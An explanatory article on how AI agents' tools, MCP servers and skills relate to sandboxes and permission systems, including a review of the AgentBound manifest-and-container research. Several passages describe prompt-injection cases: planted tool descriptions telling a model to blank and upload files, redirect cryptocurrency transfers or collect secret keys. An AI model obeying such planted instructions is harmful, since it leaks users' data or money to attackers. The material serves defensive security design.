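# How AI agents' tools and skills are tied to sandboxes and permissions

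## Agents, tools, sandboxes and permissions: the basic parts

An AI agent is a large language model (LLM) together with a program that runs it in a loop. The model outputs a request for an action, the program carries it out and returns the result, and the model then outputs another request or a message that the task is finished. Willison (2025) writes in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* that "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Coding assistants that edit files and run tests work this way, as do assistants that book meetings or file support tickets.

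A chatbot without tools can only suggest steps, which the user then has to carry out. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes the user as the chatbot's hands, opening the calendar and sending the email. The user also acts as a check, because they can decline to run a command that looks wrong. An agent carries out the steps itself, so someone has to decide explicitly what it may access. Developers disagree about where to set those permissions and which part of the system should enforce them.

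### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows one request through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The user asks for an architecture diagram in the README, the file that introduces a software project. Codex sends the model a much longer prompt, which contains standing instructions, a list of the available tools, a description of the limits on the shell, the name of the current folder and, at the end, the user's request. The model responds with either a message to the user, which ends the turn, or a request to use a tool. Here it requests the shell tool with the command `cat README.md`, which prints the file. Codex runs the command, appends the request and the output to the prompt, and sends the whole prompt to the model again. One turn can include hundreds of these rounds.

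The model keeps nothing between calls, so the surrounding program stores the record and resends it each time, as Willison explains in *How coding agents work*. A basic version of that program takes a few dozen lines of code. The record is one growing text that contains everything the agent has read so far: the user's requests, file contents, error messages and web pages.

When a model requests a file or a network connection, a separate program opens it, and the operating system checks that program's rights. An agent's permissions are therefore those of whichever process carries out the request, and two requests in the same conversation may go to processes with different rights. For example, Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex itself provides, and that tools from outside servers run outside the sandbox and have to enforce their own limits.

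### Three ways to give an agent abilities

A tool server is a separate program that offers a set of named operations. Most tool servers now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that MCP's software kits had passed 400 million downloads a month by July 2026. The model sees a short definition of each operation but not the server's code. In an example from Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a tool named `get_weather` has a one-line description and a schema, which formally states the inputs the tool accepts. Here the only input is a location, given as text. The model fills in "New York" and gets back the temperature and a short description of the clouds.

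A command-line tool is a program that the agent runs by writing a shell command, as a person would in a terminal. The model receives a single tool definition, for the shell itself, with fields for the command, the folder and a time limit. That definition gives it access to every program on the machine. The model's training covered many of these programs, and it can look up the help text for the others. Willison says that most coding agents have a dozen or more tools, and that the most powerful are those that execute code.

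A skill is a folder with an instruction file, `SKILL.md`, and optional scripts, which the agent loads when a task calls for it. It contains mostly advice for the model: steps to follow, examples, and cases that tend to go wrong. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) explains that a skill describes how to reach a goal and does not itself run, contrary to a common misunderstanding. The model chooses at run time which tools to call, so the same skill can lead to different actions each time it is used. If the folder includes a script, the agent needs a tool, usually the shell, to execute it. Marketplaces already offer more than a million skills, by the paper's count, and most users will never read the ones they install.

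### Declared capability and permission

Each of these comes with a description. A declared capability is the behavior or access stated in that description, such as that a tool only reads or that a skill needs internet access. A permission is what the running code can actually reach, whether files, network addresses, other programs or credentials. The two can differ widely, and the description alone does not make them match.

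An MCP tool's definition does not restrict what its server can do. A server may attach hints to its tools, including one that marks a tool as read-only. In a March 2026 post, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project pointed out that a server can set this hint and still delete the user's files, and it advised anyone who needs a guarantee to use network controls or sandboxing. The input schema specifies the form of a request to `get_weather`, but no field in the definition lists the files or network addresses that the server's process can access.

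Skills have similar fields. Under the Agent Skills specification, an author can note that a skill requires certain programs and internet access, but the note doesn't restrict what the skill can do. Another field lists pre-approved tools for the skill, but doesn't forbid it from using others. The specification marks this field as experimental, and support for it varies between agents.

If a tool declares more access than its process has, a call fails and someone notices. Access that the process has but the tool doesn't declare causes no failure, so it goes unnoticed until a mistake or an attacker exposes it.

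Text addressed to the model also belongs on the declared side, even when it is accurate. Codex puts a message in the prompt that describes which folders the shell can write to and whether it has network access. This saves the model some futile attempts, but the sandbox enforces the limits, with or without the message. If someone removed the sandbox, the model could ignore the message. Pirch and colleagues similarly point out that only the model applies the security rules that many agents keep in text files, so later text can override them.

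A program can still turn declarations into permissions. It might read a manifest, a machine-readable list of the resources that a tool needs, and configure a sandbox to match. It might also keep a list of grants and refuse every call that has no grant. A grant is a recorded authorization for a named caller to perform a named operation on a named resource. Enforcement depends on whether such a program exists and whether every action passes through it.

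The term "capability" can mislead, because in older computer security it means a kind of permission, and a declared capability is not one. In the older sense, a capability is an unforgeable ticket, and presenting it proves the right to use the object it names. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, the 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder from which much of the field takes its terms, gives this definition in its glossary.

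### Least privilege and deny by default

Most security engineers would apply the principle of least privilege to an agent, which means giving every program only the privilege it needs to do its job. Saltzer (1973), in *The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics*, a working note on an early time-sharing operating system, credited the rule to David J. Edwards of the US National Security Agency. Two years later, Saltzer and Schroeder included it among eight design principles, because narrow privileges limit the damage from an accident or error and leave an auditor fewer programs to examine after a misuse. Levchenko (2017), in *Principles*, was still showing their page to students of computer security.

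Deny by default appears on the same page as "fail-safe defaults", a principle attributed there to E. Glaser in 1965. The system refuses access unless a rule permits it. The reason given is that this makes mistakes easier to notice. When a rule meant to permit access fails, it blocks legitimate work and people complain, but when a rule meant to exclude access fails, it lets the request through, and in normal use nobody may ever notice. A third principle, complete mediation, requires a check on every access to every object, because a rule that some requests can bypass gives little protection.

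When Saltzer surveyed Multics in 1973, he found no serious conflict between least privilege and what the system had to do; most violations came from short-term programming convenience. Least privilege is harder to apply to agents. A compiler or command processor always does the same job, so an engineer can work out what privileges it needs. An agent chooses its steps as it goes, partly in response to what it has just read, so the least set of privileges for a task may be unknown until the task is over. Much of the disagreement over agent permissions is about how to deal with this uncertainty.

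### The confused deputy

Narrow privileges do not help if a program uses them for the wrong person. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a nearly true story about this from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there was stored in a system folder, SYSX, and the operators let it write to files in that folder so it could record usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was also in SYSX. The user presumably had no right to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and the billing information was lost.

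No single line of code was wrong. In Hardy's diagnosis, the compiler acted for two parties, held some authority from each, and could not indicate which authority it meant to use for which file. The engineers added a system call for switching between the two, but soon found that some applications needed more than two. Meanwhile, the rules for opening a file had grown to include fourteen logical operators. Limiting the compiler's licence to the statistics file would have protected the billing records, but a user could still have made the compiler overwrite the statistics file by naming it as the output file. Hardy preferred to use a capability in the old sense, where the user gives the compiler a ticket for the output file instead of a name, and the compiler uses only that ticket when it writes there.

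The term "confused deputy" has come back into use with agents. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) predicts that agents will multiply confusable deputies "at superhuman rates". An agent acts with its user's authority while reading text from many people who have none, so it faces the compiler's problem with far more people able to direct it.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that reaches the model, usually as data, and gets it to follow an attacker's instructions. Suppose a web page includes a line in small grey type asking any AI system that reads the page to end its answer with a haiku. When a user asks an agent to summarize the page, the summary ends with a haiku the user did not request. The page's author has no account on the user's machine but has still determined part of what the agent wrote. If the line instead got the agent to open a private file, this would be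 an example of Hardy's confused deputy problem.

Ordinary software separates data from instructions, using protected memory and database interfaces that treat user input only as values. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Mostafavi, 2026) attributes the weakness of agents to the loss of this separation, since natural language is both their input and their control logic. Codex still labels the parts of its prompt with roles that carry different weights, so that a developer's message should count for more than a user's. But these weights only influence the model's response and don't determine it. The MCP project states that models cannot reliably distinguish a user's instructions from ones that an attacker has planted in an email or a web page.

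Pirch and colleagues go further and treat the model as completely untrusted. They compare it to an operating system user who might fall for a phishing email, and argue that the system should stay secure whatever that user does. They think it will be infeasible for the foreseeable future to make models resist such manipulation. People who are more hopeful about training can still want limits that hold when it fails.

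### Sandboxes, containers and virtual machines

Solomon Hykes, who founded the container company Docker, defined an agent in June 2025 as an LLM "wrecking its environment in a loop", and Willison (2025) called it the best definition yet. A sandbox is any environment that limits what the code running in it can read, write or contact, and so limits what there is to wreck. The main kinds differ in how much they share with the host, the machine on which they run:

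- A process sandbox uses the operating system's own controls to restrict one program and whatever that program starts. The program still runs directly on the user's system.
- A container is an isolated set of processes with its own view of files and network. It shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system that controls the hardware and checks each access.
- A virtual machine is a simulated computer with a kernel of its own, and a microVM is a stripped-down version that starts quickly.

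Any of them can be combined with an egress allowlist, a list of the outside addresses that the code inside may contact. Saltzer and Schroeder used "confinement" to mean letting a borrowed program use data while ensuring that it cannot release the data. Isolating the file system does not achieve this if the program can still send messages.

### The documentation agent

Suppose an agent's only job is to read a code repository, fetch a library's documentation from a website, and write a README. The repository is already on the user's disk, and the documentation is public.

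| Resource | What the job needs | What it could reach with the user's full rights |
|---|---|---|
| Files to read | The one repository | Every file the user can open, including other projects, private keys and browser data |
| Files to write | `README.md` | All of the user's files, including the settings that run at each login |
| Network | The documentation site | Any address on the internet and on the office network |
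| Programs | A way to list, search and print files, and a way to fetch a page | Everything installed, including tools that publish code or manage cloud servers |
| Credentials | None | Access tokens, cloud keys and logged-in sessions |

The agent loop needs a connection to the model and usually an API key for billing. The commands it runs need neither. This is one reason to consider which parts of an agent belong inside its sandbox.

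The middle column is less settled than it looks. The agent may need access to a second site if the documentation links to one. A careful writer would also test the installation instructions before publishing them, which requires the agent to download packages and run code that strangers wrote. Someone has to decide whether a better README justifies the extra access.

The narrow version does not remove every danger either. Willison's "lethal trifecta", which the MCP project has adopted, is a set of three conditions that together make data theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. If the repository is private, the documentation agent meets all three even with the permissions in the middle column. Those permissions do limit what an attacker could take to one repository, rather than everything the user owns, and where the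 data could be sent to one website.

People disagree about who should set the limits for such an agent, and when. Some developers would offer it only typed operations from tool servers, with a program checking every call against a permission list. Others would give it a shell and written instructions, and limit the whole computer it works in. A third group would have a person or an automatic reviewer approve each risky step before the agent takes it. A fourth proposal is to split the job into stages, so that the stage that reads the website, for example, has no access to the private code.

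They disagree on four questions. Does a declared permission limit what a tool or skill can do? How strong must the isolation be, and what belongs inside it? What can still go wrong through the channels a sandbox leaves open? Which designs reliably get the README written, and at what cost?

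## The case for typed tool servers with enforced permission lists

Developers who favor typed tool servers would give the documentation agent three operations instead of a shell: read a file, write a file and fetch a web page. Each operation has a name and a fixed set of inputs, and the server behind it runs with only the permissions it declared. None of the operations publishes code or manages cloud servers, so the agent cannot request either. If the file server's own code tries to open a private key, the operating system blocks the attempt because the key's folder is not on the server's permission list.

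A typed operation makes the agent's request easy to check. Before anything runs, a program can compare the inputs with the schema and look up whether the caller may use the operation. It can also log the call under the operation's name. A shell command is free text, and its effects can be hard to predict. The permission list limits what the code behind the operation can do, which the schema does not describe.

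*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) argues that each server should declare its access needs in a permission list that people can audit and an operating system can enforce, so that an attacker who manipulates the model still cannot get past the limits. Scanners that search a server's code for signs of malice and monitors that watch its messages have to recognize an attack, while a permission list blocks anything that nobody has permitted, whether or not it looks like an attack. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) similarly advises treating every tool execution as potentially high-risk, isolating each tool with the operating system's security features, and denying a server access to any file system or internal network it does not need.

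This view fits one of the Model Context Protocol project's design principles, which is that servers should focus on specific, well-defined capabilities and the application should combine several servers. A server that does one thing needs little access, so its permission list can be short, while a server that did everything would need so many permissions that its list would restrict very little.

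### How MCP connects an agent to its tools

The host is the application the user runs, such as Claude Desktop. It creates one client for each server, and that client handles all communication with the server. The client and server exchange messages in JSON-RPC, a format in which each request contains a method name, parameters and an ID, and the reply repeats the ID.

For the documentation agent, the host might connect to a file server and a fetch server, using one client for each. Each client sends a `tools/list` request and receives its server's tool definitions. The host puts these definitions into the model's context along with the user's request. When the model generates a request to read a file, the host passes it to the file server's client, which sends `tools/call` with the tool's name and the path. The server checks the path, opens the file and returns the text, which the host adds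 to the context.

The Model Context Protocol specification distinguishes two kinds of failed tool call. A malformed message or a request for an unknown tool produces a protocol error, which the model can rarely fix. If the tool itself fails, for example because a departure date is in the past, the server describes the problem in an ordinary result so that the model can correct the date and retry.

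Giving a tool typed inputs does not necessarily limit what it can do, because its author may choose broad types. The same specification includes an example tool named `execute_sql`, which sends commands to a database. Its two inputs, a region and a query, are both plain text, so the schema accepts any query, including one that deletes a table.

Servers can be local or remote. The host starts a local server as a process on the user's machine and exchanges messages with it through standard input and output (stdio). The project's file system server works this way. A remote server runs on someone else's computers, and the client reaches it over HTTP, as with the one offered by the error-tracking company Sentry.

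Access to an online account raises a separate problem from access to the user's disk. The NSA describes a server for GitHub, the code-hosting site, that users gave blanket access to act on their behalf. A compromised tool could read a private repository and publish its contents in a public one. The server's operations had names and typed inputs, but its credential covered all of the user's repositories.

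### The revision of July 2026

Until July 2026, a client and a server began by exchanging protocol versions and supported features in a handshake. A remote server could then issue a session ID, which the client had to include in every later request. This tied the client to one running copy of the server, unless all the copies shared a record of open sessions. Model Context Protocol (2026) removed the handshake and the sessions in its July 28 revision. Each request now contains the protocol version and the client's capabilities, so any copy of the server can answer it. A client can first send an optional `server/discover` request to find out what a server supports.

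Clients should also give their name with each request. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) warns that the protocol does not verify these self-reported names, so developers should not rely on them for security decisions. A permission granted to a named caller needs separate proof of identity, such as an access token.

Without sessions, a server that has to remember something between calls gives the model an identifier, called a handle. A shopping server might return a basket number, which the model includes when it adds an item. The specification states that "a handle is a name, not a capability", using "capability" in the older sense of an unforgeable ticket. The server should therefore check on every call whether the caller may use the basket. If a server does not authenticate its callers, anyone who has the handle can use it like a ticket. For these servers, the specification advises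 making handles hard to guess and having them expire after a limited time.

Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists several changes that make it easier to enforce a permission list between the client and a remote server. HTTP requests must now include the method and the tool name in their headers. A gateway, a program that all traffic passes through, can use these to permit or refuse a call without parsing the message. A server can also have chosen inputs copied into headers, so a rule could depend on, for example, the region in a database request. The list of tools can no longer vary between connections, but it can vary with the caller's authorization, so a server may show callers only the tools they are permitted to use. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* specifies a gateway that refuses a call whenever one of its own components fails and compares each tool's schema with an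 earlier version to detect changes.

A server can still request input from the user during a call. It returns a result marked as needing input, and the client repeats the original call with the answer attached. The database company Supabase welcomed this as a way for its tools to get confirmation before running a query that would delete data. Optional features are now extensions developed separately from the core protocol. For example, the Tasks extension covers long-running jobs, and MCP Apps lets a server supply an interactive page for the host to display.

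The project also deprecated Roots, which let clients send servers a list of directories. It recommends naming directories in tool inputs or the server's configuration instead. Neither the old list nor its replacements can stop a process from opening other directories.

The authorization changes concern OAuth, the standard for letting a program act on a user's account with another service. The program receives an access token from an authorization server. An MCP client may use many such servers, and an attacker could try to make it confuse them. If a response identifies the authorization server that sent it, clients must now check that identity before exchanging the response for a token. They must also store their credentials separately for each authorization server and never reuse them with another.

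### Local servers and the user's rights

These authorization rules apply to servers reached over HTTP. Under the specification, local servers should take their credentials from the environment, the settings a process receives when it starts. The host starts the server as a subprocess, which normally has all the rights of the user who opened the host. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* acknowledges that a malicious server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run" and that anyone who wants to run a server with reduced privileges has to enforce the isolation themselves. It also states that "The SDK's stdio transport is not a sandbox", where the SDK is the project's software kit.

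MCP is a protocol for messages between clients and servers, so it can hardly restrict which files a server opens. To open a file, a server makes a request to the operating system, and no MCP message is involved. A rule restricting file access would have to specify how every host starts processes on every operating system.

The project has instead set out principles for hosts. Model Context Protocol (2025) required hosts to get the user's explicit consent before exposing data to a server. The NSA quotes the project's admission that "MCP itself cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". The July revision, published two months after the NSA wrote, did not change how isolation is handled. Maxim Zavodchik of the internet company Akamai told SecurityWeek that critical security boundaries now depend entirely on how developers implement them.

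According to the NSA, consent at installation is also weak because the operator of an approved server can often change what the server does or what data it uses without asking the user again. A limit on the process would still hold after such a change.

### AgentBound's manifest and container

AgentBound is a research system that adds such limits without changing the servers. Its AgentManifest format lets a server declare what it needs, and its AgentBox container restricts the server to what it declared and the user approved.

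Bühler and colleagues started from Android's permission system, in which each app lists its permissions in a manifest and the phone enforces them. They searched the literature on AI agents, kept 11 papers, and extracted 16 uses, such as tutoring, fraud detection and controlling robots. They broke each use down into technical actions and matched these to Android permissions. Then they compared the result with the permission system of macOS, since most MCP servers run on desktop computers. They dropped permissions tied to phone hardware, such as body sensors, and merged others, such as precise and approximate location. They also added permissions that desktop programs need, including access to environment variables, other processes and the clipboard.

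The published vocabulary has 18 entries. They cover reading, writing and deleting files; reading and setting environment variables; running commands and managing processes; outgoing, incoming and Bluetooth connections; the camera, microphone, speaker and screen; and location, notifications and the clipboard. A manifest is a file in JSON, a plain-text format that both people and programs can read. It contains a short English description of the server and a list of entries from this vocabulary.

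A manifest entry such as `mcp.ac.filesystem.read` names a general capability without specifying any files. When the agent starts the server, the user must grant a specific permission for each such capability in a consent dialog. For file access, the user chooses a folder and whether the server may write to it. For network access, the user approves an address. If the agent requests a kind of access that the manifest doesn't list, AgentBox stops the launch. The manifest of a server that contacts only one service can include that service's address, which the agent's developer can then import. Permissions that differ from run to run, such as the folder to work on, need new consent each time.

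AgentBox then starts each server in its own Docker container with no privileges except those approved. It enforces them in three ways:

- It mounts the approved folders, which makes them visible inside the container as read-only or writable. The server cannot see any other part of the user's disk.
- It passes in only the environment variables that the user approved. These often contain passwords and API keys.
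- It looks up the numerical (IP) addresses of the approved websites and writes firewall rules that permit connections to those addresses and block all others.

AgentBox's network rules are coarser than its consent dialog implies. A user approves a URL, but the firewall works with IP addresses, and many websites can share the same address. AgentBox also downloads and installs the server's package before it turns the firewall on, so any code that runs during installation has unrestricted network access. Bühler and colleagues implemented detailed control only for files, environment variables and the network. For the camera or microphone, the container could offer all-or-nothing access on some systems, but finer control would need a separate trusted program.

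### The documentation agent in AgentBox

Bühler and colleagues' running example is a documentation agent with a FileSystem server for the repository and a Fetch server for the website.

| Server | Manifest entries | What the user approves | What AgentBox sets up |
|---|---|---|---|
| FileSystem | Read files, write files | Reading the repository, writing `README.md` | A read-only mount for the code and a writable one for the README |
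| Fetch | Outgoing network access | The documentation site's URL | Firewall rules for that site's addresses |

The agent reads the code through the first server, fetches the library's documentation through the second, and writes the README. Suppose an attacker has altered one of the tool descriptions to instruct the model to blank each file after reading it and send the contents to an outside site. If the model attempts both, the write fails because the code is on a read-only mount, and the upload fails because the firewall has no rule allowing the attacker's address.

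The FileSystem server has no network access and the Fetch server has no access to files, so neither could leak the code by itself. But the model can copy text from one server's result into a request to the other, so if the code is private, all three conditions of the lethal trifecta still hold. The model could also put bad installation instructions into the README, because that file is writable.

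AgentBox restricts servers but not the host. Bühler and colleagues chose to enforce limits at the server because many agents use the same servers, and a manifest that comes with a server works for all of them. But many hosts also have their own tools, often including a shell, and calls to those do not pass through AgentBox. The typed-server view therefore holds only if the agent has no way to act except through the servers.

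### How accurate the manifests are

Few developers will adopt the system if writing manifests is tedious, so Bühler and colleagues built a generator. A language model reads a server's code and documentation and drafts a manifest, giving a reason for each entry. It does this five times, and a stronger model merges the drafts while checking the code again. Merging mostly removed capabilities the server did not need.

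The team chose the 300 servers with the most GitHub stars from PulseMCP, a directory that listed about 6,000 in September 2025, and could download 296 of them. They used the generator to produce two manifests for each server, one with AgentBound's vocabulary and one with Android's, for $99.25 in total, or about 17 cents per manifest. With the Android vocabulary, a few servers appeared to need phone permissions, such as reading text messages, because they controlled a connected phone. They did this by running commands, which AgentBound's vocabulary already covers.

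According to the generated manifests, 83.1% of servers need outgoing network access, 79.6% read environment variables, 74.1% read files and 49.3% write them. At least 57% of servers therefore need both to read files and to access the network. For these servers, the manifest alone rules out little, and most of the protection comes from the specific folder and addresses the user approves.

To check the manifests' accuracy, the team sent 96 of them to the servers' maintainers as GitHub issues. About 74% received no answer. Maintainers accepted 17 and rejected 4, and another 4 were still under discussion. The paper's headline accuracy of 80.9% counts only the 21 manifests that were accepted or rejected. Even if the maintainers who replied were typical, the sample is so small that a 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 92%. One maintainer objected that their server used only online services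 and didn't need to read files. Another wanted access limited to the exact environment variables the server used, which AgentBound does request, but at the consent stage.

The paper reports that the manifests missed nothing, because no maintainer named a missing capability. In a less favorable check, two of the researchers wrote manifests by hand for 24 servers each, spending about 20 minutes per server. They compared 17 capabilities per server, one fewer than the published list, and the generator agreed with them on 787 of 816 entries, or 96.4%. That figure overstates the generator's accuracy, since most servers need only a few of the 17 capabilities and even an empty manifest would match on most entries. By a stricter measure, 28 of the 48 generated manifests were identical to the human version. Another 14 differed in one entry, and the worst lacked four capabilities.

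Most of the errors would show up in use. In 23 of the 29 disagreements, the generator left out something the researcher had included, so the server would fail at some task. In the other six, it added a capability the researcher had not listed, and no failure would reveal the error.

### Which attacks the container stopped

The team first wrote a server designed to steal an SSH key, a private file that lets its holder log in to other machines. With no sandbox, the server read the key and sent it out. When the team blocked the network, the server could read the key but not send it. In the full sandbox, it could not read the key.

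They then tested AgentBox on 14 malicious or deliberately vulnerable servers from two public collections. It stopped the attacks from eight servers, failed to stop those from five, and stopped only some of the attacks that the remaining server combined. When a maps server and a weather server secretly switched to an attacker's address, the firewall blocked it. AgentBox also stopped a server that was harmless at first but later changed its tool description to make the agent collect secret keys, which is the kind of later change that worries the NSA.

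In one of the failures, the description of a server for telling the time contained an instruction to send cryptocurrency transfers to a different recipient. The transfers went through a second, legitimate server. The time server didn't need file or network access to redirect them, because its description was already in the model's context. The legitimate server contacted the correct payment service, and only the recipient was wrong. It was a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler.

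In another failure, a server for the messaging app WeChat was open to SQL injection, in which an attacker puts part of a database command into an ordinary input and the server runs it. The server needs its database, so AgentBox has to permit the connection, and harmful queries travel over it just as normal ones do. The other three failures were two prompt injections aimed only at the model and a flaw in a server's own logic.

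Bühler and colleagues acknowledge that access control restricts which resources a server can use but cannot distinguish good uses from bad ones. Their threat model excludes attacks that affect only the AI model's reasoning or output, so their results are strongest for the attacks the design was meant to stop.

The test conditions also favored AgentBox. The researchers wrote the manifests for ten of the 14 servers by hand, and one tester approved the specific permissions. For the other four, they used manifests generated from the original, harmless versions. In practice, an attacker who wrote a malicious server would write its manifest too, and could request access to a whole home folder and a plausible-looking address. The user would then have to spot the problem in the consent dialog.

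AgentBox slows tool servers only slightly. Across five servers on two computers, it added between 89 and 433 milliseconds to startup, excluding package downloads, and in eight of the ten cases it added between about 150 and 330. Once a server was running, reading a file, writing a file, reading an environment variable and fetching a page took on average 0.6 milliseconds longer on a Mac and 0.29 milliseconds longer on a Linux machine, far less time than a single call to the model takes.

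### Context and procedures

Some developers object that typed tools fill up the model's context, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. Each tool definition the host includes uses some of that space before the task begins. The documentation agent needs only three definitions, but an agent connected to dozens of servers could start with hundreds.

The July revision reduces the processing and requests that tool definitions require, but the definitions still take up as much of the context as before. Servers should now return their tools in the same order every time, so that the model's provider can reuse its earlier processing of an unchanged list. They must also state how long the list stays valid, which saves the client from requesting it again. A server can shorten the list by returning only the tools that the caller's authorization permits. According to the Model Context Protocol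 documentation, MCP does not dictate how an application manages context, so the host could go further and leave out a server's definitions until a task needs them. Benchmarks that compare MCP with command-line tools are a better way than argument to judge how much of the problem remains.

A second objection is that an agent can't combine separate operations into a single procedure. Suppose the agent has to list every public function from 200 source files in the README. If its only tool reads one file at a time, it makes 200 calls, and the text of every file passes through the model. A short shell command could search all the files and return just the function names.

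Supporters of typed servers can instead put the procedure in a written skill or in the server itself. A skill can describe the steps while typed tools provide the access, so the skill needs no permissions of its own. Alternatively, the server's author can offer a single operation that lists the functions in a repository. Ordinary code then reads the 200 files inside the container, and the model sees only the result. If the work takes several calls, the server can use a handle to keep its place between them.

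However, someone has to write that operation in advance. If the agent finds halfway through that it should test the installation instructions, it can't do so unless a server offers a way to run them. A developer could add a general operation for running commands, and AgentBound's vocabulary has an entry for it, `mcp.ac.system.exec`. But that entry covers every command, so the agent would in effect have a shell again.

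## The case for a shell and written instructions inside a confined computer

Other developers would give the documentation agent its own disposable computer, with a copy of the repository, a shell, the usual programs and a network rule that permits a few outside addresses. A written skill would describe how the team likes its READMEs. If the agent finds halfway through that it should test the installation instructions, it can run them without anyone having written an operation for this in advance, provided the network rule includes the site that hosts the packages.

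One reason to prefer a shell is that models see a great deal of code in training but few tool calls. In *Code Mode*, a post for the internet company Cloudflare, Varda and Pai explain that tool calls begin and end with special markers that never occur in ordinary text. Developers therefore have to teach models to make tool calls with invented examples, while millions of open source projects supply real code. This explanation is plausible, but Varda and Pai give no measurements to support it. Developers also train models specifically to use the shell. OpenAI's shell tool requires a model trained to propose shell commands, which means GPT-5.2 or later, according to *From model to agent* (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026).

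An agent can also combine commands freely, as in the one-line search for public functions across 200 source files. If no existing program fits, the agent can write one. Xu and colleagues contrast the shell with OpenAI's older code interpreter, which runs only Python. Through the shell, an agent can also run Go or Java programs or start a web server. In *Code execution with MCP*, Willison (2025) reported having stopped using MCP with coding agents because command-line programs and code libraries achieved the same goals more effectively. This is one experienced programmer's preference, and it concerns coding, where most of what an agent needs is already on the machine.

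The remaining argument is that a boundary around a whole computer is easier to maintain than separate permissions for each tool server. Each server needs its own permission list, which someone has to write, review and revise when the server changes. The boundary is a single set of rules about files, network addresses and credentials. It covers every program inside, including scripts the agent has just written, which nobody could have described in a manifest beforehand.

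### What a skill contains

A shell lets an agent do many things but gives it no information about how a particular team does them. Skills supply that part. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* compares writing one to putting together an onboarding guide for a new employee. A skill for the documentation agent might be a folder like this:

```
readme-writer/
├── SKILL.md
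├── scripts/list_functions.py
├── references/house-style.md
└── assets/template.md
```

The format requires only `SKILL.md`, which starts with a short header:

```
---
name: readme-writer
description: Writes and updates README files for software
  libraries. Use when the user asks for a README or an
  installation guide.
---
```

Agent Skills' *Specification* limits a skill's name to 64 characters and requires it to match the folder's name. The description can have up to 1,024 characters and should state what the skill does and when to use it. Optional fields cover the license, the unenforced notes on requirements and pre-approved tools, and anything else the author wants to record.

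The body follows the header and is ordinary text in any format. For this skill, it might tell the agent to run `list_functions.py` first, follow the house style, and try every installation command before including it. The project's validation program checks only the form of the header and does not compare the description with the instructions.

### How an agent loads a skill

An agent loads a skill in three levels, so a large collection of skills takes up little of the model's context. The sizes below are in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes.

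| Level | What enters the context | When | Size | In the README skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Name and description of every installed skill | At startup | About 100 tokens per skill | The header's two fields |
| 2 | The body of `SKILL.md` | When the model selects the skill | Under 5,000 tokens recommended | The steps for writing a README |
| 3 | Other files, or the output of scripts | When a step calls for them | Nothing until used | The text of the style guide, or the list of functions that the script prints |

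In an example from Anthropic's product documentation, *Agent Skills*, an agent loads a skill using only a shell and a file system. The request is to extract the text from a PDF and summarize it. At startup, the prompt contains the name and description of a skill called `pdf-processing`. The request matches the description, so the model issues the shell command `cat pdf-processing/SKILL.md`, and the skill's instructions enter the context as the command's output. The instructions refer to a second file, `FORMS.md`, for filling in forms. This request involves no forms, so the model doesn't read that file and continues with the extraction.

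With *n* skills installed and *k* of them in use, the first two levels take up roughly 100*n* + 5,000*k* tokens at most, if authors keep to the recommended size. Forty skills with one in use would take up about 9,000 tokens, while loading all forty bodies at startup could take 200,000.

The saving depends on the model selecting the right skill. In *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) write this selection as a function *r*(*q*, *m*) that equals 1 if a skill with name and description *m* applies to the request *q*, and 0 otherwise. The model, rather than a conventional program, judges whether the skill applies, using a description that the skill's author wrote. An author can therefore make a skill more likely to load by wording its description to fit more requests.

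*@Skills* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is already happening. It estimates that an agent can reliably select among fewer than a hundred installed skills, a limit inferred from several known weaknesses of long prompts, including that descriptions at the top of a long conversation lose influence and compete with one another. The user isn't told when the model misses a relevant skill. Skill developers respond by filling descriptions with instructions about when to load the skill, and the main skill from the payments company Stripe has about 150 words of them. Yin and colleagues measured between 50 and 280 tokens per installed skill, which the agent has to process with every message. Most of them work for a company that sells a competing way to deliver skills. Still, Anthropic's statement that users can install many skills "without context penalty" is too generous, since its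 own figure is 100 tokens per skill.

Scripts use less context than the other parts of a skill, because an agent can run them without loading their source code. For example, Anthropic's PDF skill includes a Python script that lists every field in a form, so the model can get the list without reading either the script or the PDF. A script also does the same thing each time, whereas a model that writes equivalent code for each request may write it differently. An agent can still read the source first, and Anthropic advises skill authors to say clearly whether a file is meant to be run or read.

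The drawback, as Li and colleagues point out, is that the model may act on a result without any information about the code that produced it. If the script also copies files elsewhere, its output need not show this. Supporters of confinement would answer that they never relied on the model to inspect the script, since the sandbox restricts the code whether or not anyone has read it.

### From a product feature to an open standard

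Anthropic released skills on October 16, 2025, having developed them while working on its coding agent, Claude Code. The agent did general work well but often lacked the procedural knowledge that business tasks need. According to Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026), developers published thousands of skills within weeks and wrote programs to load them into other companies' agents, including OpenAI's Codex.

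Anthropic published the format as an open standard on December 18, 2025. Mahesh Murag, a product manager at Anthropic, told VentureBeat that Microsoft had already adopted skills in its VS Code editor and in GitHub. A day later, Willison (2025) called the specification "quite heavily under-specified" and noted that OpenAI was not on the list of adopters. OpenAI added skills to the Codex documentation the next day.

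In October 2026, Anthropic gave the standard to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, which already oversaw MCP. By then more than 70 agent platforms supported skills, and users had installed them nearly 280 million times. Jones writes in the foundation's announcement, *Agent Skills*, that a steering committee drawn from several companies will govern the project. Anthropic has proposed starting with versioned releases, a formal process for changes, and security guidance for people who write and install skills.

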